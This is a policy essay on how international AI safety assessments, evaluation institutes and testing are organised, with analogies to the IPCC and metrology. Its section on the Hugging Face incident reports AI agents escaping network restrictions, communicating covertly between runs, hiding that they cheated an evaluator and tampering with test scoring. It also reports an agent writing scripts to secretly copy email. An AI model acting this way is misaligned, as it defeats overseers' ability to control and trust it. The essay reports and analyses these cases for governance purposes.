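| Acting on findings | Partly | No | No | No | No | No | The EU AI Office; elsewhere, governments if they choose |

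The EU AI Office, which has legal powers, does most of the institute work listed in the rows on incidents and on acting on findings.

### Why there are two assessments

In August 2024, before the Network or the UN Panel existed, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* that no single organisation could write the assessment governments needed. Their paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, grew out of a workshop with researchers from Oxford. They thought an ideal assessment would involve every government, cover all the important issues, meet high scientific standards and come out at least once a year. But each of these aims makes the others harder to achieve.

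Governments are more likely to accept a report they helped to write, but involving them takes time. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, representatives of 195 countries approve the summary line by line, and a full cycle takes five to seven years. A narrow report on the dangers of advanced AI can come out much faster, but it may not interest countries that worry more about missing out on the technology. Ireland's representative complained that even the interim Safety Report was "excessively negative" in tone. A report based only on peer-reviewed papers would be rigorous but out of date, because the newest research often skips peer review and companies keep much of the best data to themselves.

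Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would write a broad one with its member states over several years. Independent scientists outside the UN would write a narrow one on advanced AI every year.

About half of this happened. The Safety Report became the narrow, yearly assessment, but the General Assembly filled the UN Panel with 40 independent experts and also asked it for a yearly report. The closest precedent in the Carnegie paper is the UN's committee on atomic radiation, whose scientists report to the General Assembly without needing governments to approve the text. Pouget and colleagues thought this model would work less well for AI, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids economic questions.

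The UN Panel has been faster than Carnegie expected a UN process to be. Its members published a preliminary report four months after they first met. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, a thematic brief on an attack by OpenAI's agents, followed on 21 September, 70 days after the attack ended. But this speed mostly confirms the Carnegie argument, because the members gave up some rigour and some government backing to get breadth and speed. They kept governments out of the drafting, had little outside review, and released the brief as an "advance unedited version" that they will update on the same web page.

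The division of subjects has held up less well. Bengio narrowed the Safety Report in February 2026 partly so that it would complement the UN Panel. Seven months later, the Panel's first brief covered loss of human control, which is one of the Safety Report's main subjects and was not among the topics the Panel had announced in July. An urgent incident is a good reason to change plans, but the two bodies do not seem to have a public agreement on who covers such a subject. Pouget and colleagues had suggested a formal memorandum.

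They also wanted the yearly report to move from the British government to a permanent host, and rated three candidates. The OECD scored well on competence but was "mixed" on independence and inclusiveness. The International Science Council, which links scientific bodies around the world, scored well on independence and inclusiveness, but they were unsure of its competence. They rated the network of institutes "weak" on inclusiveness and "strong" on robustness, meaning that political disputes were unlikely to distort its work. The robustness rating now looks too generous, because the United States stayed out of the 2025 test of AI agents, and in autumn 2026 the White House asked companies to hold models back from the British institute.

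### The case for a single report

Two reports take more resources than one. The scarcest resource is probably experts' time, because each assessment needs dozens of people who understand the most capable models well, and there are few of them. A ministry with only two officials working on AI has to read both reports and work out where they differ.

Governments can also quote whichever report suits them. The Safety Report's wording on whether models recognise tests is firmer than the Panel's, so a government that wants to delay new rules can quote the Panel, while one that wants them sooner can quote the Safety Report. With a single report, they would at least have to argue from the same wording.

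The assessment by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a weak check on the Safety Report, because the two bodies share Bengio and some other experts. The Panel also takes some of its central claims from the Safety Report. One is the "evidence dilemma", in which governments either decide before the science is ready or wait until it may be too late. The Panel opens its chapter on governance with this dilemma and cites the Safety Report for it, so the two reports are not independent sources for the claim.

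As the shared chair, Bengio can tell each group what the other is doing, but if he overlooks something, both reports may omit it. Pouget and colleagues recommended including some of the same experts in both groups as a way to coordinate, but also warned that some countries might reject a UN report that leaned too heavily on the independent one.

Having two reports still seems worthwhile, mainly because they reach different governments. The United States has no nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel, but two Americans sit on the UN Panel, where developing countries also have many more seats. If only one assessment could continue, Pouget and colleagues thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be the most workable.

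### Many publishers of testing advice

Someone who wants to test a model in late 2026 can consult the Network's guidance, NIST's draft, the British elicitation protocol, Singapore's guide to testing applications or Japan's two guides from 2024. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice must meet its evaluation requirements. SC 42 and IEEE write standards, and the signatories of the Paris Call have promised a common evaluation framework of their own.

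Much of this overlap is harmless. The Network built its guidance largely from its members' texts, so the texts agree on most points, and some differences are necessary because testing a hospital chatbot requires different advice from testing a model's hacking skills. But the guidance was meant to make evaluators' scores comparable, and the publishers revise their texts separately. If two evaluators follow different versions, nobody can safely compare their scores.

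All this advice has not yet produced a common standard. In the same month that the Network finished its guidance, the UN Panel wrote that jurisdictions had "no comparable evaluation standards". That was a little harsh, since ten Network members had just agreed on a method, but no government has to use it. Small evaluators probably suffer most, because they can't spare someone to compare the documents. Japan's point-by-point comparison of its business guidelines with the NIST framework shows how an institute could help, though it covers only two texts.

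### China's place

China takes part in both assessments but is not in the Network. It has a nominee on the Safety Report's advisory panel and two scientists on the UN Panel. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) identifies the scientists as Jian Wang, founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Haitao Song, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute.

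China's testers do not work with the Network, which leaves a large gap. According to figures the UN Panel cites for 2025, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, so China produced about a third of the total.

Many Chinese models are open, so any institute can download and test them, as CAISI did with DeepSeek's. The bigger problem is that the Network's members know much less about how Chinese evaluators work, what they find before a release and what goes wrong inside Chinese companies. Chinese evaluators also had no official role in the Network's guidance and have little reason to adopt it.

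The UN Panel can't fill this gap, because Wang and Song serve as individuals and the Panel does no testing. Keeping China at a distance is understandable, because Network members would say less about jailbreaks or weapons tests with a strategic rival present. That concern is much weaker for basic methods, such as how to score an answer or keep a log, which the Network publishes anyway.

### Countries without an institute

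Most countries have no institute, and in 2024 Pouget and colleagues expected that to continue for the foreseeable future. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a UN count showing that 118 countries, most of them in the global South, take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy.

Countries outside the Network have more of a voice on the UN Panel than in the Network. Even if every EU country counts as part of the Network, 22 of the Panel's 40 experts come from countries outside it, including Ethiopia, Burkina Faso, and Saint Kitts and Nevis.

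But a seat on the Panel does not help a health ministry find out whether an AI system is safe in the local language. The Panel gives the example of Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation has turned a message about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. Finding an error like this takes Tigrinya speakers, a sensible method and some money, but no classified knowledge or unreleased model. No international body is responsible for bringing these together, and the Network's test of safeguards did not include Tigrinya among its ten languages.

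Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, told Goldberg in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation* that AI risks arise not only at the frontier but wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or an understanding of local conditions. If he is right, the institutes leave out much of what these countries need to test when they concentrate on the most capable models.

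The British institute gives away its testing software, and the UN supports a network for building AI skills. UN Secretary-General António Guterres described the network at a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, in November 2026. He said it had 27 centres in five regions and that he had proposed a global fund for building AI skills, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). AI skills can mean anything from what a school course teaches to the ability to evaluate a model, so the number of centres does not show how many countries can now test one.

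### Findings that nobody repeats or has to act on

The Network's joint tests compared methods and did not set out to confirm an institute's published result. No institute has much reason to repeat another's test alone. Doing so can take nearly as many resources as the original test, and a successful repeat only confirms the first team's result. Repeating a test on an unreleased model also requires the developer's consent. As a result, the two assessment bodies often have to rely on numbers that only one team has produced.

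The EU AI Office is the only member of the Network that can force a developer to reduce a risk, so even a well-confirmed finding obliges very few people to act. Some caution about imposing obligations is sensible, because scores can be wrong and developers who face an automatic penalty for a bad result will be less willing to let testers in. But there are many options between an automatic penalty and no duty at all. At present, most governments can receive a worrying result from their own institute without having to act or explain why they didn't.

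In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron argued that companies should have to agree to the principles of the Paris Call to gain access to markets, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. This condition could put real pressure on companies, but it would tie them to general principles and not to the result of any particular test.

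### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack?

In July 2026, AI agents taking part in OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets. Over the previous weeks, agents had got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that should have stayed separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that no human directed the individual steps.

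Hugging Face reported the attack to local police before it knew who was responsible (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). OpenAI revealed its part on 21 July. In August, METR and Redwood Research published an outside review of what had happened inside OpenAI. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reported the review's main findings. The agents had divided up the work and shared discoveries, and some had tried to interfere with the scoring of their own tests. Some of the tasks had been effectively impossible to complete as intended.

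By early November, a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission, a coalition of state attorneys general and four individual states had also opened inquiries into the case, according to *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026).

No international body had the task of investigating. The Network works on test methods, the Safety Report reviews research, and the OECD's database only records incidents. The UN Panel came closest with its brief, but its mandate covers existing research, so the members relied on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed, METR's investigation and wider studies. They could interpret this evidence but had no power to demand more.

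That limitation mattered because people disagreed about the cause. OpenAI writes in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the attack mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that its models had resorted to "misaligned strategies", which conflict with what their developers want, to solve hard tasks. Nguyen and colleagues object to words such as "rogue" and "misaligned". They argue that an inquiry into the models' behaviour, rather than the test environment and management's decisions, risks building the company's defence for it.

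In its press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do.

To find out how much each cause contributed, an investigator would want OpenAI's logs, its managers' messages and the internal research model behind most of the attack. METR and Redwood could examine technical records, but only with OpenAI's cooperation. The American authorities are better placed to question managers, but they will mainly want to know whether anyone broke the law rather than how to prevent the next incident.

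This case may not have needed an international investigator. Two outside groups had published their findings by the end of August, and OpenAI is subject to American law. But those findings depended on a company being willing to disclose what had happened. A government whose hospitals were attacked by a foreign developer's agents might have no way to get the logs. Britain's planned unit for investigating rogue agents could have the same difficulty with a company abroad.

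A single inquiry will also miss patterns. The Panel points out that no organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every pattern. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI disclosed six more cases of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, and OpenAI disclosed another on 18 November. In the November case, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspected the behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist planted instructions, but was not sure. If another developer has seen the same thing, no international body has the job of connecting the two cases.

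In China too, Fudan University's commentary, published a few days before the attack, called for unified channels for reporting incidents and said that companies' self-assessments were far from enough.

### "Thematic, partial and ad hoc"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI thinks developers, governments and scientists lack a proper place to talk. Its preliminary report lists the AI summits, three conferences, SC 42, IEEE, the OECD's partnership, the Network and several other venues, and calls each "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The members suggest, as one promising option, a UN-based platform that would run continuously, include every country and complement the existing venues.

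The members' description of these venues as ad hoc, thematic and partial fits some better than others. The summits are ad hoc, but SC 42 has fixed procedures and the Network meets regularly. SC 42 and the Network are thematic by design, and there seems to be little reason for a technical standards committee to also discuss jobs or child safety. The most serious criticism is that the venues are partial, because so many countries have no seat in any of them. The members cite no study to support their description.

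Governments want to discuss AI. Gill told Goldberg that 135 countries mentioned it in their speeches to the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with about 50 a year earlier. The UN could also bring China and the United States together with countries that have no institute, which the Network cannot do with its present membership.

However, a platform would add one more venue to an already long list, and the UN has only just started its yearly Global Dialogue. Developers may say very little about a model's weaknesses in front of 193 governments. Pouget and colleagues thought that the UN lacked a secretariat as knowledgeable as the British institute and would struggle to build one. Guterres himself said in Bridgetown that institutions created after the Second World War, including the UN, were "not adequately equipped" for the shift of power from states to companies.

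Above all, more discussion would not fill the gaps in the table of tasks. A platform would not repeat a test or examine a developer's logs unless governments also gave it staff and powers, which the Panel did not suggest.

Guterres at first went further than the Panel. On 23 November he called on states to develop a framework for managing AI risk within a year, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). At the close of the summit, he asked them "to begin discussions" on such a framework. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade states to start those discussions.

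## How else could the work be divided?

Climate science and metrology, the science of measurement, both combine many national bodies with an international one. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews research that others have done, much as the UN Panel does for AI. Metrology institutes measure the same object and publish how far their results differ. AI safety institutes have so far done this mainly for practice. Both arrangements take years to produce results, and neither requires a company's permission to study its subject. Researchers have also proposed that AI safety institutes specialise, or that governments build a joint safety laboratory.

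### Climate science: many researchers, one review

Universities, national laboratories and other research groups study the climate, and the IPCC assesses what they publish. It does no research, modelling or measurement of its own (IPCC, 2024). Its authors use a fixed vocabulary to say how confident they are in each finding. Their Sixth Assessment Report cited more than 66,000 sources.

A shared vocabulary would also help readers compare the two AI assessments. The Safety Report and the UN Panel use different terms in their findings on models that can tell when they are being tested, so readers can't tell whether the two disagree about the evidence or only word it differently.

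An IPCC report goes through three rounds of comments, which the IPCC (2024) describes in a fact sheet on its review process:

1. Experts comment on a first draft. The IPCC encourages every interested expert to take part.
2. Experts and governments comment on a second draft and on a first version of the summary for policymakers.
3. Governments comment on the final summary in writing, then meet to approve it line by line.

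IPCC authors answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the IPCC later publishes the drafts, comments and answers. The Sixth Assessment Report drew 206,478 comments. With that many, each of the UN Panel's 40 members would have to write more than 4,000 answers. But the Safety Report's writers get far fewer comments, so they could easily follow the IPCC's example.

Governments debate only the summary line by line and accept the chapters behind it as a whole, according to the IPCC (2024) fact sheet on approval. The report's authors join the debate to make sure every change still fits the evidence. This approval process gives governments a stake in the result. In 2009 the IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, told a UN summit that the world's governments had "full ownership" of the latest report. But *Governmental Approval*, a scholarly chapter on the practice, warns that governments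 may sometimes make the reports irrelevant to policy.

Most of the five to seven years in a full cycle presumably go into writing, reviewing and approving the text. The rule on sources is not the main reason a cycle takes that long, because the Sixth Assessment could cite papers that journals had accepted up to one to three months before the final draft.

### Metrology: many institutes, one object

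When a national metrology institute calibrates a scale, it issues a certificate stating the scale's accuracy. A buyer abroad needs to know whether another country's institute would have got the same result. In 1999 the institutes agreed to recognise each other's certificates and to prove their skill by measuring the same things. The International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM) drew up the arrangement, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), near Paris, coordinates it. By 2021 the arrangement covered 258 institutes, according to BIPM's *Revised CIPM MRA documents* (2021).

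The main check is a "key comparison". BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) sets out the steps:

1. An expert committee chooses what to compare and appoints a pilot institute, which writes a detailed protocol.
2. The pilot institute sends an object, such as a metal weight, round the participants. Each measures it by its own methods and reports a value with its uncertainty.
3. If a result looks odd, the pilot institute asks the participant to check for numerical errors, but does not say how large the discrepancy is or in which direction.
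4. The participants agree on a reference value and calculate how far each result lies from it.
5. The committee approves the report, and the BIPM publishes the results under the institutes' names.

Suppose an institute's result for a weight is 3 milligrams above the reference value, and the uncertainty of that difference is 2 milligrams. The result does not agree with the reference value, and the institute can't withdraw it unless something outside its control, such as damage to the weight, caused the error. If the result also contradicts the accuracy the institute claims in the public database, its regional organisation has 90 days to present a plan to correct the problem. If the problem persists for six months, the organisation has to ask for the claim to be suspended.

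This arrangement is about as loose legally as the Network. The text in BIPM's *Reconnaissance mutuelle des étalons nationaux de mesure* (2003) is not a treaty and creates no binding obligations, and each institute remains wholly responsible for its own measurements. The members still accept strict rules, because a certificate that nobody abroad recognises is worth much less. So the Network's voluntary basis does not explain its lack of such rules. The AI institutes may have less to gain from them, since no market depends on one government accepting another's AI evaluations.

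Comparisons are slow. The object should not travel for more than 18 months, and results are normally due in three years, occasionally two. The CCM, the expert committee for mass, describes its own comparisons as "usually multi-year efforts" in its *Key Comparison Report Template* (2022), and it allows up to six months between the last measurement and the first draft of the report.

To save time, usually no more than three institutes per region measure an object that travels from one to the next. Some of these institutes then join a regional comparison with their neighbours, which links the neighbours' results to the original reference value.

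Comparisons also take a lot of work. CIPM's *Recommendations from the Working Group* (2016) called for the amount of checking to depend on the risk, with no increase in total effort. Henson and Guliyeva, in *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*, later counted more than 1,700 comparisons and more than 25,000 recognised measurement capabilities, or about 15 for each comparison. Metrologists compare the main techniques rather than every capability, and decide in advance "how far the light shines", meaning which other claims a good result can support.

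### What AI lacks

AI evaluators often need a developer's permission before they can start, whereas climate researchers in any country can study the same atmosphere and metrology institutes can pass a reference weight from one to the next.

Companies also have much of the evidence and expertise. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI website, counts 51 notable models from industry in 2023 and 15 from universities. It adds that by 2022 over 70 per cent of people with AI doctorates were moving to industry, while under 20 per cent stayed in academia. An "IPCC for AI" that relied mainly on university research would therefore miss much of this evidence and expertise.

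AI models also change too fast for either timetable. The British institute estimated that the length of the cyber tasks they can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that rate held, the newest models could complete tasks about 14 times as long at the end of an 18-month comparison as at the start.

AI evaluators can share an open model more easily than laboratories can share a metal weight, which can only be in one place at a time and may be damaged on the way. An open model is a file, so ten institutes can download identical copies, start on the same day, and probably finish a comparison in weeks. With a closed model, the developer would have to give several institutes access and keep the same version available until the last one had finished.

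Metrologists also agree on what they are measuring, but nobody has defined a unit of hacking skill. Averaging several institutes' scores could mislead. On the pilot's reading test, the three institutes' scores average about 78. Compared with that average, the American team's score would look almost five points too high, although it was the closest to the model's best performance. For a dangerous ability, a better reference value is probably the highest score left after checking for cheating and scoring errors.

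The Network's joint exercises were closest to what the BIPM calls a pilot study, which establishes how to measure something in a new field or trains the participants. Metrologists do not normally accept a pilot study alone as proof that an institute can do the work. If the Network wants to go beyond pilot studies, it could draw on experienced people at NIST, which houses the American institute, and LNE, one of the French partners. Both had staff in the group that reviewed the metrology arrangement in 2016.

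| | Climate science | Metrology | AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who produces the evidence | Universities and national research groups | National metrology institutes | Developers, institutes and outside researchers |
| Main check | Experts and governments comment on drafts | Several institutes measure one object | Review by two assessment bodies; few repeated tests |
| Time | Five to seven years | Two to three years | A result may be out of date within months |
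| Access | Mostly open | The pilot institute supplies the object | Free for open models; otherwise mostly up to the developer |

### Specialisation by subject or region

Each institute could specialize in work that the others leave to it. *AI Safety Institutes*, another essay on the OECD's AI website, suggests that countries might divide testing by geography or theme. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) gives the example of one institute working on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model when it produces an answer, while another tests how much models help people acquire biological skills.

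Pouget and colleagues suggested regional institutes, so that governments that can't afford their own could pool their money. An East African institute, for example, could test models in Kiswahili for several countries, and perhaps also in smaller languages, such as Tigrinya, that no institute covers now.

Specialisation suits small institutes because a team of ten can become very good at one subject. But it makes every member depend on the others' priorities. If only one institute tested models for biological risks and a new government gave it other work, no one in the Network would be doing those tests. Even while the testing continued, the other members would have to take many of the institute's findings on trust, because it could not share the most sensitive details and they would have no specialists to judge the rest.

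### Coverage or checking?

If ten institutes could each run four evaluations a year, they could run 40 in total. Together they would cover 4 topics if they all tested the same ones, 20 if two institutes tested each topic, and 40 if only one did.

Now suppose that one evaluation in ten gives a misleading answer, perhaps because of a fault in the scoring software, and that these faults are unrelated. The figure is invented, but it may not be too pessimistic, since one of the three institutes in the pilot's mathematics test had such a fault. On average, the plans would turn out like this:

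| Plan | Topics covered | Topics where the tests disagree | Topics where every test is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody repeats a test | 40 | – | 4 |
| Two institutes test each topic | 20 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| All ten test the same topics | 4 | 2.6 | Almost none |

Without repeats, the institutes get 36 topics right and 4 wrong, but they don't know which 4. With two institutes per topic, they find three or four disagreements and can compare logs to see who made the mistake. If they can always tell, they end up with almost 20 right answers and hardly any wrong ones. Having all ten institutes test the same topic is wasteful, because the last few add almost nothing.

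The better plan depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Suppose a right answer does 1 unit of good and a wrong one does *c* units of harm. Testing everything once then has a net value of 36 − 4*c*, and testing everything twice has a net value of 19.8 − 0.2*c*. Testing twice is therefore better if a wrong answer does more than about 4.3 times as much harm as a right one does good. This threshold would fall below 2 if 20 per cent of evaluations were misleading, and rise above 9 if only 5 per cent were.

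A wrong answer about a chatbot's knowledge of cooking does little harm, but a false assurance that a model can't help someone make a weapon could do harm far greater than four times the benefit of a correct answer. Using the same plan for every topic would therefore be a mistake. The institutes could test 30 topics once and use the other 10 slots to repeat the tests where a wrong answer could do the most harm.

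Institutes should repeat some reassuring tests as well as the alarming ones that people naturally want to check. Singapore's scoring fault made a model look worse at mathematics than it was, and the faulty hacking challenges in the 2025 exercise probably made agents look less capable too. Repeating only alarming results would catch false alarms but miss errors that make a model look safer than it is.

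Repeating tests also works less well if the institutes share software. Suppose half of the faults come from a program that both teams use. With two tests per topic, both would then be wrong on about one topic in 20, five times as many as in the table, and no disagreement would alert the teams. For the most important repeats, the second team should therefore write its own scoring program instead of using a shared tool such as Britain's Inspect.

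Metrology offers a clearer template for organising such repeat tests than any proposal for AI. Two institutes could agree on a protocol, test the same AI model separately and submit their results before seeing each other's. They could also commit in advance to publishing both results, even if these were embarrassing. Metrologists let each participant use its own methods. This would suit AI too, because a second team that copied every prompt would not find out whether better prompts raise the score.

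### When some institutes can do more

The ten institutes are far from equal, and *AI Safety Institutes* lists differences in their technical skill, legal mandate and type of access. If one institute can examine a model's inner workings and another can only send it questions, their tests don't really duplicate each other, even if they study the same topic.

Suppose three of the ten institutes can test unreleased models, and together they have 24 of the 40 slots. If each has 8, two institutes can test each of 12 topics. But if one has 18 and the other two have 3 each, they can do this for only 6 topics. The largest institute then has 12 slots left, and the other two have none left to check the work done in them.

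Giving the strongest institute more money therefore lets it cover more topics but doesn't get its findings checked by another institute. Governments that want important findings confirmed would do better to build up the second- and third-strongest institutes. Access to models matters just as much. If the largest of the three lost access to a model, as Britain did with Mythos 5.1, the other two together could test at most 3 topics twice.

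The other seven institutes have 16 slots, which they could use for open models, local languages and products on sale in their countries. They can also check the larger institutes' work without running a model, for example by reading transcripts or rescoring a sample of answers. Some of their own work would be hard to check within the Network. If only Kenya has enough Kiswahili speakers to judge a model's answers, a second opinion would have to come from a university or a neighbouring country.

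Metrologists have faced similar inequality among their institutes. The CIPM group recommended that experienced institutes mentor newer ones, and that newer ones first take part in comparisons and later lead them. It also considered comparisons between two institutes a cheap way for a newcomer to show competence. The Network could do the same with Kenya and Canada, which are not on record as having run a model in the joint exercises. They could start by repeating a simple test on an open model under supervision.

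### A central laboratory

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible international bodies, with separate ones for building consensus and doing research. A Commission on Frontier AI, similar to the IPCC, would bring experts together to assess the risks and opportunities of AI. An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models for safety research. One precedent for it is CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The other two bodies would set standards and spread access to AI.

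This separation makes sense because the commission would need members from many countries and some distance from politicians, while the laboratory would need skilled engineers, tight security and the models themselves. Bengio co-wrote the paper, and both assessments he now chairs resemble the commission, but nobody has built the laboratory. Ho and colleagues thought Britain's planned Foundation Model Taskforce might become a multilateral research effort, but it grew into a national institute.

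Other researchers have proposed similar laboratories. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists a "CERN for AI Safety" among several kinds of joint project and notes that projects such as CERN have fixed costs that universities and even some countries can't afford. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) adds that a joint project could spread the cost of safety research and let leading nations exchange findings securely.

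The comparison with CERN fits some AI safety work better than other work. A particle collider has to be built as a single machine, but institutes can test models separately. A shared laboratory would help most with research that needs enormous computing power, such as training large models in different ways to see which turn out safer. It would help less with ordinary evaluations, where skilled staff and access to models are often scarcer than computing power.

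Ho and colleagues doubted that such a laboratory would get enough access to models, and thought that taking safety researchers away from the leading companies might not be worthwhile. Several of them worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, so they knew the companies' work well but also had a stake in the answer. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* warns that a joint project could spread technology with dangerous uses and give companies an excuse to do less safety research themselves. It recommends strict security, limits on membership, and part-time or advisory posts for the companies' own researchers.

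Limits on membership would bring back the argument over China. An international laboratory would not solve the access problem, because in September 2026 it would have depended on the White House and the developers, as the British institute did. If it replaced the national institutes, nobody would be left to repeat its tests, so it would be more useful as an eleventh institute alongside them.

### Assessors who can ask for a test

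The assessment bodies could also have the power to order missing tests, which would go further than the main published proposals. The yearly report that Pouget and colleagues proposed would have summarised existing research without running new studies. Ho and colleagues came closer, because they recognised that there was little research on advanced AI to assess. Their commission could hold workshops and publish research agendas to attract scientists to neglected questions, but it would not have funded the research.

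In practice, the UN Panel might notice that only one team has tested an important claim, such as CAISI's finding that agents built on DeepSeek's models were unusually easy to hijack. It could publish the question and ask institutes to volunteer. Two institutes that had not done the original work would agree on a method, run the tests and publish the results. The institutes would not need permission to test DeepSeek's models, because the models are open. The Panel would then assess the new evidence along with the old.

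Pouget and colleagues suggested using trusted intermediaries between companies and scientists for closed models. An intermediary could receive a company's test results or usage data, remove or combine the sensitive parts, and pass on the rest. They thought the safety institutes were well placed to do this. The assessors would then get better evidence without handling a model.

An assessor that chooses the tests could pick those likely to support what it already believes, and might be reluctant to criticise work it had ordered. Publishing the question and method before the tests begin would reduce this risk, as would leaving the institutes free to publish whatever they find.

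The UN Panel's mandate covers only existing research, so it probably couldn't pay for a test today. But nothing obvious in the mandate stops its members from listing the tests they most want to see, and a test that an institute has run and published counts as existing research. Governments could give the Panel a budget for commissioning tests when the General Assembly reconsiders its terms of reference.
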